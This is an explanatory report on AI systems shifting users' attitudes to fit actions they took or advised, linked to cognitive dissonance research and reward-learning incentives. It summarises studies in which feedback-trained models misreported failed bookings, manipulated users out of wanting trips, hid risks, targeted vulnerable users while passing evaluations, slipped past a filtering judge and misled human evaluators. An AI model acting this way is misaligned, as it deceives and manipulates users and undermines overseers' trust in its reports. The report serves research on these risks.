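# Manipulation and belief change by AI systems: when people's attitudes come to fit what an AI did or advised

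## Beliefs that follow actions: the question and the terms

People sometimes think differently after dealing with an AI system. Much of the research on this concerns persuasion, where a chatbot argues for a position and researchers check whether the reader has moved towards it. In a related kind of change, a person's attitudes come to fit what an AI system did on their behalf or advised them to do. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people's attitudes come to fit their own actions and choices, mostly by getting people to do or choose something and then asking what they think of it. With assistants that book, buy and write for their users, the one who acts may not be the one whose attitude changes.

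Suppose a user going to a conference asks an assistant to book a quiet hotel near the venue. The assistant books a lively one further away. It then explains that the choice suits the user because the restaurants are better there and other people from the conference will be in the bar. The user stays three nights and, when a colleague asks, says they prefer this sort of place to the quiet one they requested.

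Perhaps the assistant had a better idea of what the user would enjoy than the user did. Or perhaps it got the booking wrong, and the user's wishes then moved to meet the booking. A five-star rating in the app would fit both stories. Such a rating is after-the-fact approval: the person gives it once the action is over and they have heard the reasons for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the point in general terms. If the only test of a system is whether it satisfies the preferences people express, the test cannot separate a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. (Why a system might drift towards shaping them depends on how developers train it.)

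### Three routes

In the hotel case, the assistant makes the booking first and justifies it afterward. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an agent can explain itself during planning, before it carries out the plan, after some or all of its actions, or only at the very end. An explanation given before the booking is a proposal that the user can refuse. After the booking, the user already has a reservation and may face a cancellation fee. They can still contest or reverse the action, but they have to do something to get back to where they started.

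The assistant might instead recommend the lively hotel and leave the user to book it. Here the user complies, and the action is their own. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how online platforms usually infer what people like from what they consumed or clicked. A system that learns this way would record a taste for lively hotels whether or not the user had one.

On the remaining route, the assistant supplies words and the user adopts them. Suppose the user starts a message to the colleague, "I went for this hotel because", and the assistant completes it with "I like to be where people are". Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people over replays of their own writing sessions and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, and the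 researchers had prompted the assistant, which ran on an older GPT-3 model, to take a side. Suggestions appeared when the writer paused, typically for two seconds, which was often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers read the suggestion, considered whether they agreed, and built on it. Topics that the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers did not notice the influence and felt in full control because they could always edit.

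A biased AI writing assistant can shift people's attitudes as well as their text. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. After writing with a biased assistant, people gave survey answers that had moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

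These routes differ a good deal in how much the user does. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence has made a statement, and someone who presses the button has made a choice. In the original hotel case, the user only asked for something else and then didn't cancel. Most of the older psychology is about a person's own behaviour, so it applies least directly when the assistant does everything.

### Belief, attitude, preference, report

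A person has a belief when they take something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief. For example, the user believes that the lively hotel is a twenty-minute walk from the venue. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as someone's general evaluation of a target, which can be favourable or unfavourable, weak or strong. The user's dislike of noisy hotels is an attitude. (Philosophers also call belief an attitude, but in a different sense.) A preference is comparative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its form as "Agent A prefers X to Y".

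Preferences, attitudes and beliefs can change separately. Suppose the user wanted quiet only in order to sleep, and the assistant truthfully points out that the lively hotel has very thick windows. The user's preference between the two hotels may now reverse because their belief about how well they would sleep there has changed, while their attitude to noise at night stays the same.

Kanwal and Tran build this separation into a small model. At any moment there is a state of the world x, a state of the person's preferences θ, and a state of the person's beliefs about the world b. The system takes an action a, inside an interaction structure m, which covers how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. The next state of all three then follows a probability distribution

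P(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m).

In the hotel case, a is the booking, and m includes the fact that the reasons come after it. The model is a sketch, and the sizes of the effects are still an open question. It differs from standard reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) mainly because the system's actions can affect preferences, θ, which standard practice treats as a fixed standard for judging the system. In this model, a preference shift is a change in θ caused by the system that is meant to serve those preferences.

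An attitude report is the answer a person gives when asked about their attitude. Researchers can observe these reports but not the attitudes themselves, and they can't easily use behaviour as a substitute. *Attitudes and Attitude Change* (Albarracin and Shavitt, 2018) explains that psychologists have dropped overt behaviour from the definition of attitude because liking a candidate does not guarantee a vote. Attitudes and behaviour also diverged in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), where the kinds of AI conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led the most people to act, for example by signing a petition.

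Psychologists also disagree about what lies behind a reported attitude. If people retrieve attitudes stored in memory, change is hard to explain, but if they construct an attitude each time, partly from their mood, then attitudes are always changing. Albarracin and Shavitt think both happen, and Tormala and Rucker likewise describe some attitudes as stored and others as made on the spot. In the hotel example, a user who has hated noisy hotels for twenty years has a definite attitude for the assistant to change, whereas one who typed "quiet" without much thought may have had no settled attitude.

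### What "genuine" can mean

When the user praises the lively hotel, a sceptic may ask whether the preference is genuine. This combines three separate questions. Did the user's attitude change, or only what the user reports? Does the change last, meaning that researchers can still measure it against a control group after a stated delay? Did the assistant cause the change legitimately?

A real change in attitude may not last. The user may really enjoy the street noise on the second night but have lost the taste for it by the next conference. The enjoyment also doesn't show whether the assistant's reasons were honest. Nor does a lasting answer prove that the attitude changed. The user can give the same answer six months later because people remember what they have said and may not like to contradict it. Tormala and Rucker describe Herbert Kelman's distinction between compliance and internalization.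 Compliance is behaviour that wins someone's favour or avoids a penalty, and it needs no attitude behind it, so a user who was only complying might choose the quiet hotel when next booking alone. Internalization is behaviour that expresses the person's own values and so continues when nobody is watching.

The change could be both real and lasting even if the assistant had invented a story about building works next to the quiet hotel. If the story were true, the user would end up with the same attitude for the same length of time, and only the assistant's conduct would differ. An assistant can also behave well, giving its reasons beforehand and asking permission, and the user's liking may still fade by the end of the week or never start.

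Changing someone's preferences need not be objectionable. People often consent to it, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out, and many users would not want a recommender that could never change their tastes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* distinguishes two things a person might care about: what their preferences are or will become, and how those preferences form. The hotel user might be glad to have become more sociable and still resent that it happened through a booking made against instructions. Asking the user afterwards does not settle whether the change was acceptable. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions is that the person would endorse the course of events, judging from the preferences they end up with. A user whose preferences the assistant had changed enough would meet this condition,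 so it is not sufficient alone. Kanwal and Tran list other conditions too, including limits on manipulation, a term whose definition is disputed.

### How researchers measure the change

*Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science* recounts how, in the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone paired statements with numerical scales to calculate how far a person was for or against something. A researcher could likewise ask the hotel user to rate lively hotels from 0 to 100 before and after the trip. A rise from 40 to 52 would not by itself show that the assistant had any effect. The user may have had a good week, or given an unusually low rating the first time. Asking the question may also have affected the rating, since, as Kanwal and Tran stress, people often form a preference only when someone asks for one.

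A control group deals with much of this. The researcher recruits many users and lets chance decide who gets the assistant (random assignment), so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Both groups give ratings before and after. For example, if ratings rise from 40 to 52 in the group with the assistant and from 40 to 46 in the control group, the effect is the difference between the two rises, 6 points. Random assignment also lets the researcher skip the first rating. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith skipped it in the field's best-known experiment, published in 1959, and compared what three groups thought of a dull task afterwards.

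Six points on one scale are hard to compare with half a point on another, so researchers divide the difference between the group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. The result is the effect size d. If the standard deviation is 25, then d = (52 − 46) / 25 = 0.24. According to Albarracin and Shavitt, an effect of this size means that about 59% of treated people hold a more positive attitude than the middle of the untreated group, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. They put the typical effect of a single message or intervention at around d = 0.22, which they call small, so an assistant that moved its users by 0.24 would be about as effective.

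For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers use percentage points. If 30% of the control group would book a lively hotel next time and 36% of the assistant's group would, the effect is 6 percentage points, or a relative rise of 20%. Some persuasion researchers also call a single point on a 0-to-100 rating scale a percentage point. All these figures are averages, so a six-point effect can mean that everyone moved a little, or that one user in ten moved by 60 points and the rest did not move.

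An experiment's measurements depend on what its control group does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports on 2,144 people in the United States who disagreed with most economists on some question of economic policy. Each person was randomly assigned to see a blank screen, a note about bias in no particular direction, or one of two warnings that the model leaned towards the opposing party. They then talked with ChatGPT for three rounds and answered the question again. The control group saw the blank screen but also had the conversation, so comparing the groups shows how a warning affects persuasion, but not how much the conversation persuaded people compared with no conversation.

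The hotel case offers a similar choice of control groups. Comparison with a group that stays at home would not separate the effect of the assistant's reasons from the effect of enjoying the trip. A group that gets the same hotel without the reasons would isolate the effect of the explanation, and a group that reads the same reasons but gets no booking would show how much the booking added.

A demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher expects and answer accordingly, is harder to remove. A control group cancels it only if its members have as many clues as the treatment group about what the researcher expects. Indirect measures, such as the speed of people's reactions to a word or picture, are designed to avoid self-report. But in a meta-analysis that Albarracin and Shavitt cite, one such measure of racial and intergroup attitudes correlated with behaviour at only 0.15 and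 0.12.

### Four views of the hotel user

Suppose researchers have done all this and the hotel users do report liking lively hotels more. There are four main views of what happened.

The oldest explanation is that inconsistent thoughts cause discomfort, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, and that people change one of the thoughts to relieve it. The user wanted a quiet hotel but is sleeping above a bar and did not cancel the booking. Deciding that lively hotels are better after all removes the inconsistency.

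Daryl Bem proposed that people who are unsure of their attitudes infer them from their own behaviour, much as an observer would, and that they need not feel any discomfort for this to happen. In his account, the user looks back on three nights in a lively hotel and concludes that they must like such places.

A more modest view is that only the user's stated attitude changes. On this view, the user finds it awkward to admit that the assistant ignored a plain request, so they tell the colleague that the hotel was a good choice, but they would say something else in private.

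Another explanation is that people change their minds because the AI gave them information and arguments they found convincing. This user, for example, now knows about the restaurants and the bar. If this explanation is right, reading the same reasons without any booking should have had much the same effect.

The same remark to a colleague fits all of these views. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues note in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) that dissonance and self-perception also often lead to indistinguishable predictions in the classic experiments. Different views can also be true of different people. Russell Fazio and colleagues argued in 1977 that self-perception applies when behaviour roughly agrees with a person's attitude and dissonance when it clashes. A user who was nearly indifferent to noise and a user who could not stand it might then say the same thing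 about the hotel for different reasons.

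## Why an AI system might move a user's beliefs towards what it has done

Developers adjust AI systems using ratings, and many of those ratings come from people who have already seen what the system did and read its explanation. For a chat assistant, they might collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users, or pay raters to choose between two answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict these judgements, then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If an explanation raises the rating of an action, training makes that kind of explanation more common, just as it makes good actions more common.

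### The hotel case in numbers

Suppose the conference user would rate a stay in the quiet hotel 8 out of 10 and a stay in the lively one 5. The assistant succeeds in booking the quiet hotel only 60% of the time, and when it fails, the user ends up somewhere they would rate 2. Trying for the quiet hotel is therefore worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 on average. The lively hotel always has rooms, so booking it is worth 5. But if the assistant explains afterwards why the lively hotel suits the user, the user's rating rises from 5 to 7.

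| What the assistant does | Score by approval afterwards | Score by earlier preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Tries for the quiet hotel | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Books the lively hotel, says nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Books the lively hotel and explains | 7 | 5 |

The assistant should try to book the quiet hotel to satisfy the preferences the user had when making the request, but it would get a better rating afterwards by booking the lively one and explaining the choice.

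Suppose that, before training, the assistant tries for the quiet hotel in 80% of cases, books the lively one without comment in 15%, and books the lively one and explains in 5%. Its average rating is 5.58. Many reinforcement learning methods make a behaviour more likely when its rating is above the average and less likely when it is below. Trying for the quiet hotel is rated 0.02 above the average, while booking the lively one and explaining is rated 1.42 above it. After enough rounds of training, the assistant will almost always book the lively hotel and explain. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't want to change the user's mind and has no model of it. It can also happen without training, because a company that ran two versions of its assistant for a month and kept the better-rated one could end up with an assistant that behaves the same way.

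The explanation earns its 2 points only for the hotel that the assistant booked, so the pressure is towards whatever the system did rather than towards an opinion its makers hold. Like the five-star rating in the app, the score doesn't show why the user gave it.

The result depends on the numbers. If an explanation added less than 0.6 points, trying for the quiet hotel would score higher. If the assistant could get the quiet hotel more than five times in six, trying for it would average more than 7 points and the incentive would disappear. If the assistant also explained its failures, raising their score from 2 to 4, trying for the quiet hotel would average 6.4, still too little. The incentive is strongest where the request is hard to carry out and the user is easy to persuade.

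### Which of the user's preferences count

In standard reinforcement learning, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a score for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state". It covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. As in Kanwal and Tran's model, the system's action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ comes with its own reward function R_θ. One booking can then have two values, 5 under the user's earlier θ and 7 under the later one, and the developer has to decide which of them to use. Over an interaction that runs from step 0 to step H, the main options are:

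- initial reward, which scores every step by θ_0, the person as they were at the start;
- real-time reward, which scores each step t by θ_t, the person as they are at that moment;
- final reward, which scores every step by θ_H, the person as they are at the end.

Final reward is the approval people give after a system has acted. The case for using it is that people's judgement often improves with time, but this doesn't account for the possibility that the system itself changed their judgement. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is close to final reward, because raters look back at finished outputs. They suggest this may be why models flatter people, sound more authoritative than they should, or leave things out.

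The difference between real-time and final reward can be seen in the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Under real-time reward, showing him the first one loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Under final reward, converting him produces a gain even if there is only one step, because only the converted Bob gives a score.

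Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how θ develops with how it would have developed had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best under it makes θ develop differently. The hotel case under after-the-fact approval meets this definition, because the best policy includes the explanation. Some researchers have proposed making systems short-sighted so that they can't benefit from changes in people. That can prevent slow campaigns of influence, but it wouldn't help here, because the explanation and the rating are part of the same exchange.

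All this assumes that the system knows how the user would rate things. A system that is still learning what the user wants can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so it brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the higher reward by choosing to ask the mother.

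In their notation, h is the complete history of what the agent did and observed, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. The expected reward function is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R.

The process is "unriggable" if, from any point in the history, the average of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is "riggable", as it is for the child whose parents are known to disagree. The process is "uninfluenceable", a stricter condition, if the answer depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what both think.

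An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. A win for white and a win for black are still equally likely to be the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

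With a riggable process, an agent may even give up reward to get the answer it prefers. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, it still asks her and gets 9, although losing the point makes asking her the worse choice whether the child should become a banker or a doctor. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' small grid-world experiments, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent avoided asking them and went for the banker's money. It counted its reward as 4.9, but under the correct reward function it earned −0.1. An assistant with the same fault might avoid asking the hotel user "Do you mind noise?" if a clear answer would commit it to the harder booking.

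These toy examples show that an incentive exists under stated assumptions, but not how strong it is in a product or whether training would lead a system to act on it.

### A simulated recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used a simulation to test whether training leads a recommender to act on this incentive. Each simulated user's preferences were represented by an angle, and at the start these angles clustered around 130 degrees. Users at certain other angles chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. The researchers trained a short-sighted recommender to maximise engagement at the current step, and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise it over the whole interaction.

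They then scored each recommender by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if shown random content. They also trained a third recommender by reinforcement learning with all three scores in its objective, so that moving users' preferences would lower its overall score.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random content |
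|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement by shifting users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by those users' initial preferences. The penalty lowered engagement by about 2 points and raised the score under initial preferences by more than 6.

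The researchers set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that this may not be true of real settings. They also assumed something close to the belief change this report is about, since their simulated users adopt more "convenient" preferences, partly fitting what they want to what they expect to be shown. So the study shows that reinforcement learning will exploit this tendency if people have it, but whether they do is a question for psychology.

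### Language models trained on ratings

The experiment closest to the hotel case is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked with users simulated by other language models, which also rated the conversations. The researchers labelled the conversations with especially high or low ratings, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

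In one setting, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and over training it stopped doing so. Often it said that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, and sometimes it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In that last response, the model tries to make the user want the trip less after failing to book it.

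The researchers tried to stop this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. A judge can check a claim that a flight is booked against the record, but a remark about the weather that puts the user off booking may be true.

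In another setting, the model advised simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. Those who did it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it does reproduce the route in which a user acts on advice and then judges the adviser by how the action felt.

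In a third setting, where the model acted as a therapist, the researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement would win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A company that looked only at averages could miss this behaviour.

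The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and when the researchers asked for reasons afterwards, the model described its advice as harmless. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model produced its answer, so it does not show that the model intended to manipulate the user or that its concern for the user was sincere. The incentive affects the model's behaviour whatever its intentions.

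The same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. But all the users were simulated, and the ratings came from models told what to reward. The study shows that training can produce messages that push users' wishes towards what the system managed to do, but not that these messages would change a real person's wishes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people as evaluators. In a reading test, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and then argued for its choice, in the same order as in the hotel case. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each time to decide which answer was right. In a programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions.

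RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. More importantly, evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers. On the reading test, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another, and on programming it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found the models' invented evidence more convincing.

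Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In the version on the blog site of ICLR, the conference that published the original paper, they say they do not doubt the general point that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Carroll also co-led the study with the simulated users. The figures of 24 and 18 points are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the other experiments remain unresolved because only one was corrected.

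It is also uncertain how much sycophancy comes from training on ratings. Williams and colleagues note that earlier work found sycophancy in language models but did not establish how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from the text the models had already learned from. In their own political setting, the model was highly sycophantic at the start, and training made it more so, until it agreed with even the most extreme views.

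### Ratings in real conversations

The largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. An automated tool that kept the conversations private rated each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

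Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some conversations the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, or told users that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others it wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send unchanged.

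Two findings from Sharma and colleagues bear on the incentive argument. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The researchers also tested a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on invented prompts it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more potential to distort.

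This is still a correlation. People looking for confirmation may rate any agreeable answer highly, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer. They mostly measured potential rather than actual effects, since a transcript rarely shows what a person ends up believing. But in some cases users appeared to adopt conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed and to act on them. Others sent messages that the assistant had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their later judgement differed from their approval during the conversation, and training on thumbs-up ratings would use only that approval.

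In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust the assistant more.

In none of these studies did researchers observe an AI agent completing an action for real people and then changing their attitudes to fit it. Williams and colleagues observed both the action and the steering, but not with real people. Wen and colleagues studied real people, but the model was defending its answer to a test question, and the results are in dispute. Sharma and colleagues studied real people without a control group. The experiments with biased writing assistants did measure a change in real attitudes, but the researchers had added the bias deliberately, so the results show that an assistant can change people's attitudes, not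 that training would lead it to do so. A direct test would need an agent that makes real bookings and a control group that gets no explanation.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to score the action by the preferences the user had beforehand. In the hotel case, trying for the quiet hotel then scores 5.6 and trying for the lively one scores 5, with or without an explanation. This assumes that the user had a stable preference to record, which is often doubtful. Even when there is one, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that the method can keep people from changing their preferences. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the method favours keeping him that way and pulling him back if he starts to doubt. Recording his preferences again every few months may not help, because by then Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is.

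The method also does not remove every reason to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, which would turn him into someone who is miserable with the result.

Developers can also use the later rating but subtract a penalty for changing the user, as in the simulated recommender. With a penalty of λ per point of shift, the lively hotel with an explanation scores 7 − 2λ, and any λ above 0.7 makes the quiet hotel the better choice. The shift is hard to measure. The recommender study's baseline was the preferences people would have had with random content, which it presents as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could look up their true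 preferences. When they estimated the preferences from clicks instead, as a company would have to, the penalised system still beat the unpenalised one, 15.52 to 3.36 on the three scores added together.

Another approach removes the reward for changing the user's preferences without adding a penalty. The developer scores the booking by the rating the user would have given if the assistant had never explained it. The assistant can still explain the booking, and the user may still change their mind, but the lively hotel's score stays at 5. In causal terms, the developer removes the path that runs from the explanation through the user's preferences to the score, and keeps the direct path from the booking to the score.

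Armstrong and colleagues describe a version of this for systems that are still learning what people want. Suppose a developer tells a system to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and seal in an envelope an hour from now. The system could write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to the function that would have been in the envelope had the system never been switched on, the system gains nothing by writing its own. In the grid world, an agent that learned from this kind of instruction went straight to the right goal and scored 9.9, while the ordinary agent scored 9.5 because it first had to collect an answer it could already predict. The drawback is that the developer must specify a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify the learning process while the system runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable.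 An assistant that lets users correct it is therefore likely to have this problem.

Developers could also collect the rating once the consequences are known, which would expose false promises better than changed preferences. The hotel user would rate the booking after three nights instead of on reading the explanation. If the assistant had promised a silent room above the bar, the user would have found out by then. Similarly, in the 2024 paper, a recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead does not, because users lose trust. But if the explanation has given the user a lasting taste for lively hotels, the late rating will also be 7, because it is still a final reward.

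Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that people might object to or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing. Their own proposal allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before or after any change, would find the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one where no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. In the hotel case, suppose that having no assistant is worth 4 to both the earlier and the later user. Trying for the quiet hotel is worth 5.6 to both, while the lively hotel with an explanation is worth 5 to the earlier user and 7 to the later one. Both policies pass, but the earlier user prefers the first and the later user prefers the second, so the rule does not determine which to choose.

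### If the explanation is true

The main objection to these remedies is that people change their minds for good reasons. If the user wanted quiet only in order to sleep, the true information about the thick windows makes 7 the better estimate of how much they will enjoy the lively hotel. Scoring by the earlier preferences would make the assistant pursue the quiet hotel, with an expected value of 5.6 and a 40% chance of a stay worth 2, when it could have given the user a 7. The penalty would apply equally to a true statement about the windows and an invented one. Cutting the causal path would not penalize the statement, but it would give the assistant no reason to find out about the windows or mention them.

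A possible reply is to hold the user's tastes fixed while correcting their beliefs, by asking how last week's user would have rated the lively hotel if they had known the truth about the windows. This gives the right answer in both cases, a rating of 7 if the windows are thick and 5 if the assistant made them up. Kanwal and Tran's model makes the question easy to state because it separates beliefs (b) from preferences (θ). Carroll and colleagues' θ contains both, so their initial reward preserves the user's mistakes along with their tastes.

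Someone still has to check the facts and decide which ones matter. An assistant can mention the windows and leave out the karaoke without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues class objectives of this type as "privileged reward" because these objectives treat one way of evaluating things as correct, and the developer has to choose which one.

The reply also doesn't cover people who learn what they like by trying it. Kanwal and Tran cite the philosopher John Dewey's view that people's goals form as they act and change with the results. A user who has never stayed anywhere lively can't say in advance how much they would enjoy it, however many facts they have about the hotel. If they enjoy it, their new rating reflects something they have learned about themselves. The rating also reflects any effect the assistant's explanation had on how they experienced the stay.

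These cases can be mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep every number in Bob's example and change only the story so that the influence seems welcome. Suppose an assistant has talked one user into liking the wrong hotel, while another user has discovered a better kind of hotel. Their values of θ can match both before and after the change, and their ratings can match throughout. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know what the assistant said, whether it was true, and how it changed the user's mind.

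## The view that people change attitudes to relieve inconsistency

In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, Festinger counted opinions, beliefs and knowledge of one's own behaviour as thoughts. Two thoughts are inconsistent if they bear on each other and the opposite of one follows from the other. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of Paul, who speaks out against cruelty to animals while eating a steak.

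People can relieve the discomfort of such a clash in several ways. The hotel user could cancel and pay the fee. They could trivialise the matter ("it's only three nights") or deny responsibility for it ("the assistant booked it, not me"). They could justify the booking with a new belief, such as that the quiet hotels were probably full. Or they could decide that they like lively hotels. On this view, people should tend to choose the easiest way, which is often to change their attitude. By the third night, the user can't cancel the booking and is unlikely to forget the stay, but they can still easily come to like the noise.

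An outside reason for acting against an attitude should reduce the discomfort. If the user's employer had insisted on the lively hotel, staying there would not clash with wanting quiet, because the order would explain it. So the weaker the outside reason, the more the attitude should change, a prediction that surprised many psychologists.

### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the prediction by paying people to lie. Participants did dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board. The researchers then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks had been interesting. A control group did the tasks but did not lie about them. Afterwards everyone rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The control group averaged −0.45, according to another textbook chapter also called *Cognitive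 Dissonance*. People paid $20 gave ratings close to that, while people paid $1 averaged +1.35.

According to the reinforcement theory of the time, the larger reward should have changed people's attitudes more. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so people who got it could go on thinking the tasks were dull. A dollar was a poor reason, so the people who got $1 brought their opinion closer to what they had said.

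These ratings fit the theory, but they don't show that anyone felt uncomfortable. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested for discomfort by giving people a pill they could blame it on. Participants who could attribute their tension to the pill changed their attitudes less after writing against their own views. This makes sense if discomfort drives the change, since someone who thinks a pill is making them tense has no reason to revise an opinion. The result is harder to explain with Bem's self-perception view, which does not require any tension. In 1994, Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine found that people feel discomfort after writing against their own views and that it eases once their attitude has changed.

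By then, most researchers were varying how free people felt instead of how much they were paid, since having no choice is also an excuse. In the usual experiment, which psychologists call induced compliance, everyone writes an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds half of them that they may refuse and tells the other half to write. The people who were reminded usually ended up closer to the position they had defended. Two meta-analyses found average effects of d = 0.81 and d = 0.51. Both are well above the 0.22 that Albarracin and Shavitt give for a single message or intervention.

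But the groups in these experiments were small. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, collected 104 studies from more than 50 years and found an average of about 17 people per condition. Zanna and Cooper had 70 people in seven conditions. A researcher needs 86 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, about the average for published social psychology. None of the 104 studies had that many, and none of the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. With 17 people per group, only a large difference will be statistically significant. If journals mostly print significant results, the average published effect will be too high.

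### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, set out to repeat the standard experiment with a large enough sample. They based it on a 1983 study in which Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students write about banning alcohol on campus. With ten students in each group, Croyle and Cooper found an effect of d = 2.40, which would put about 99% of one group above the other group's average. For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. Reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data.

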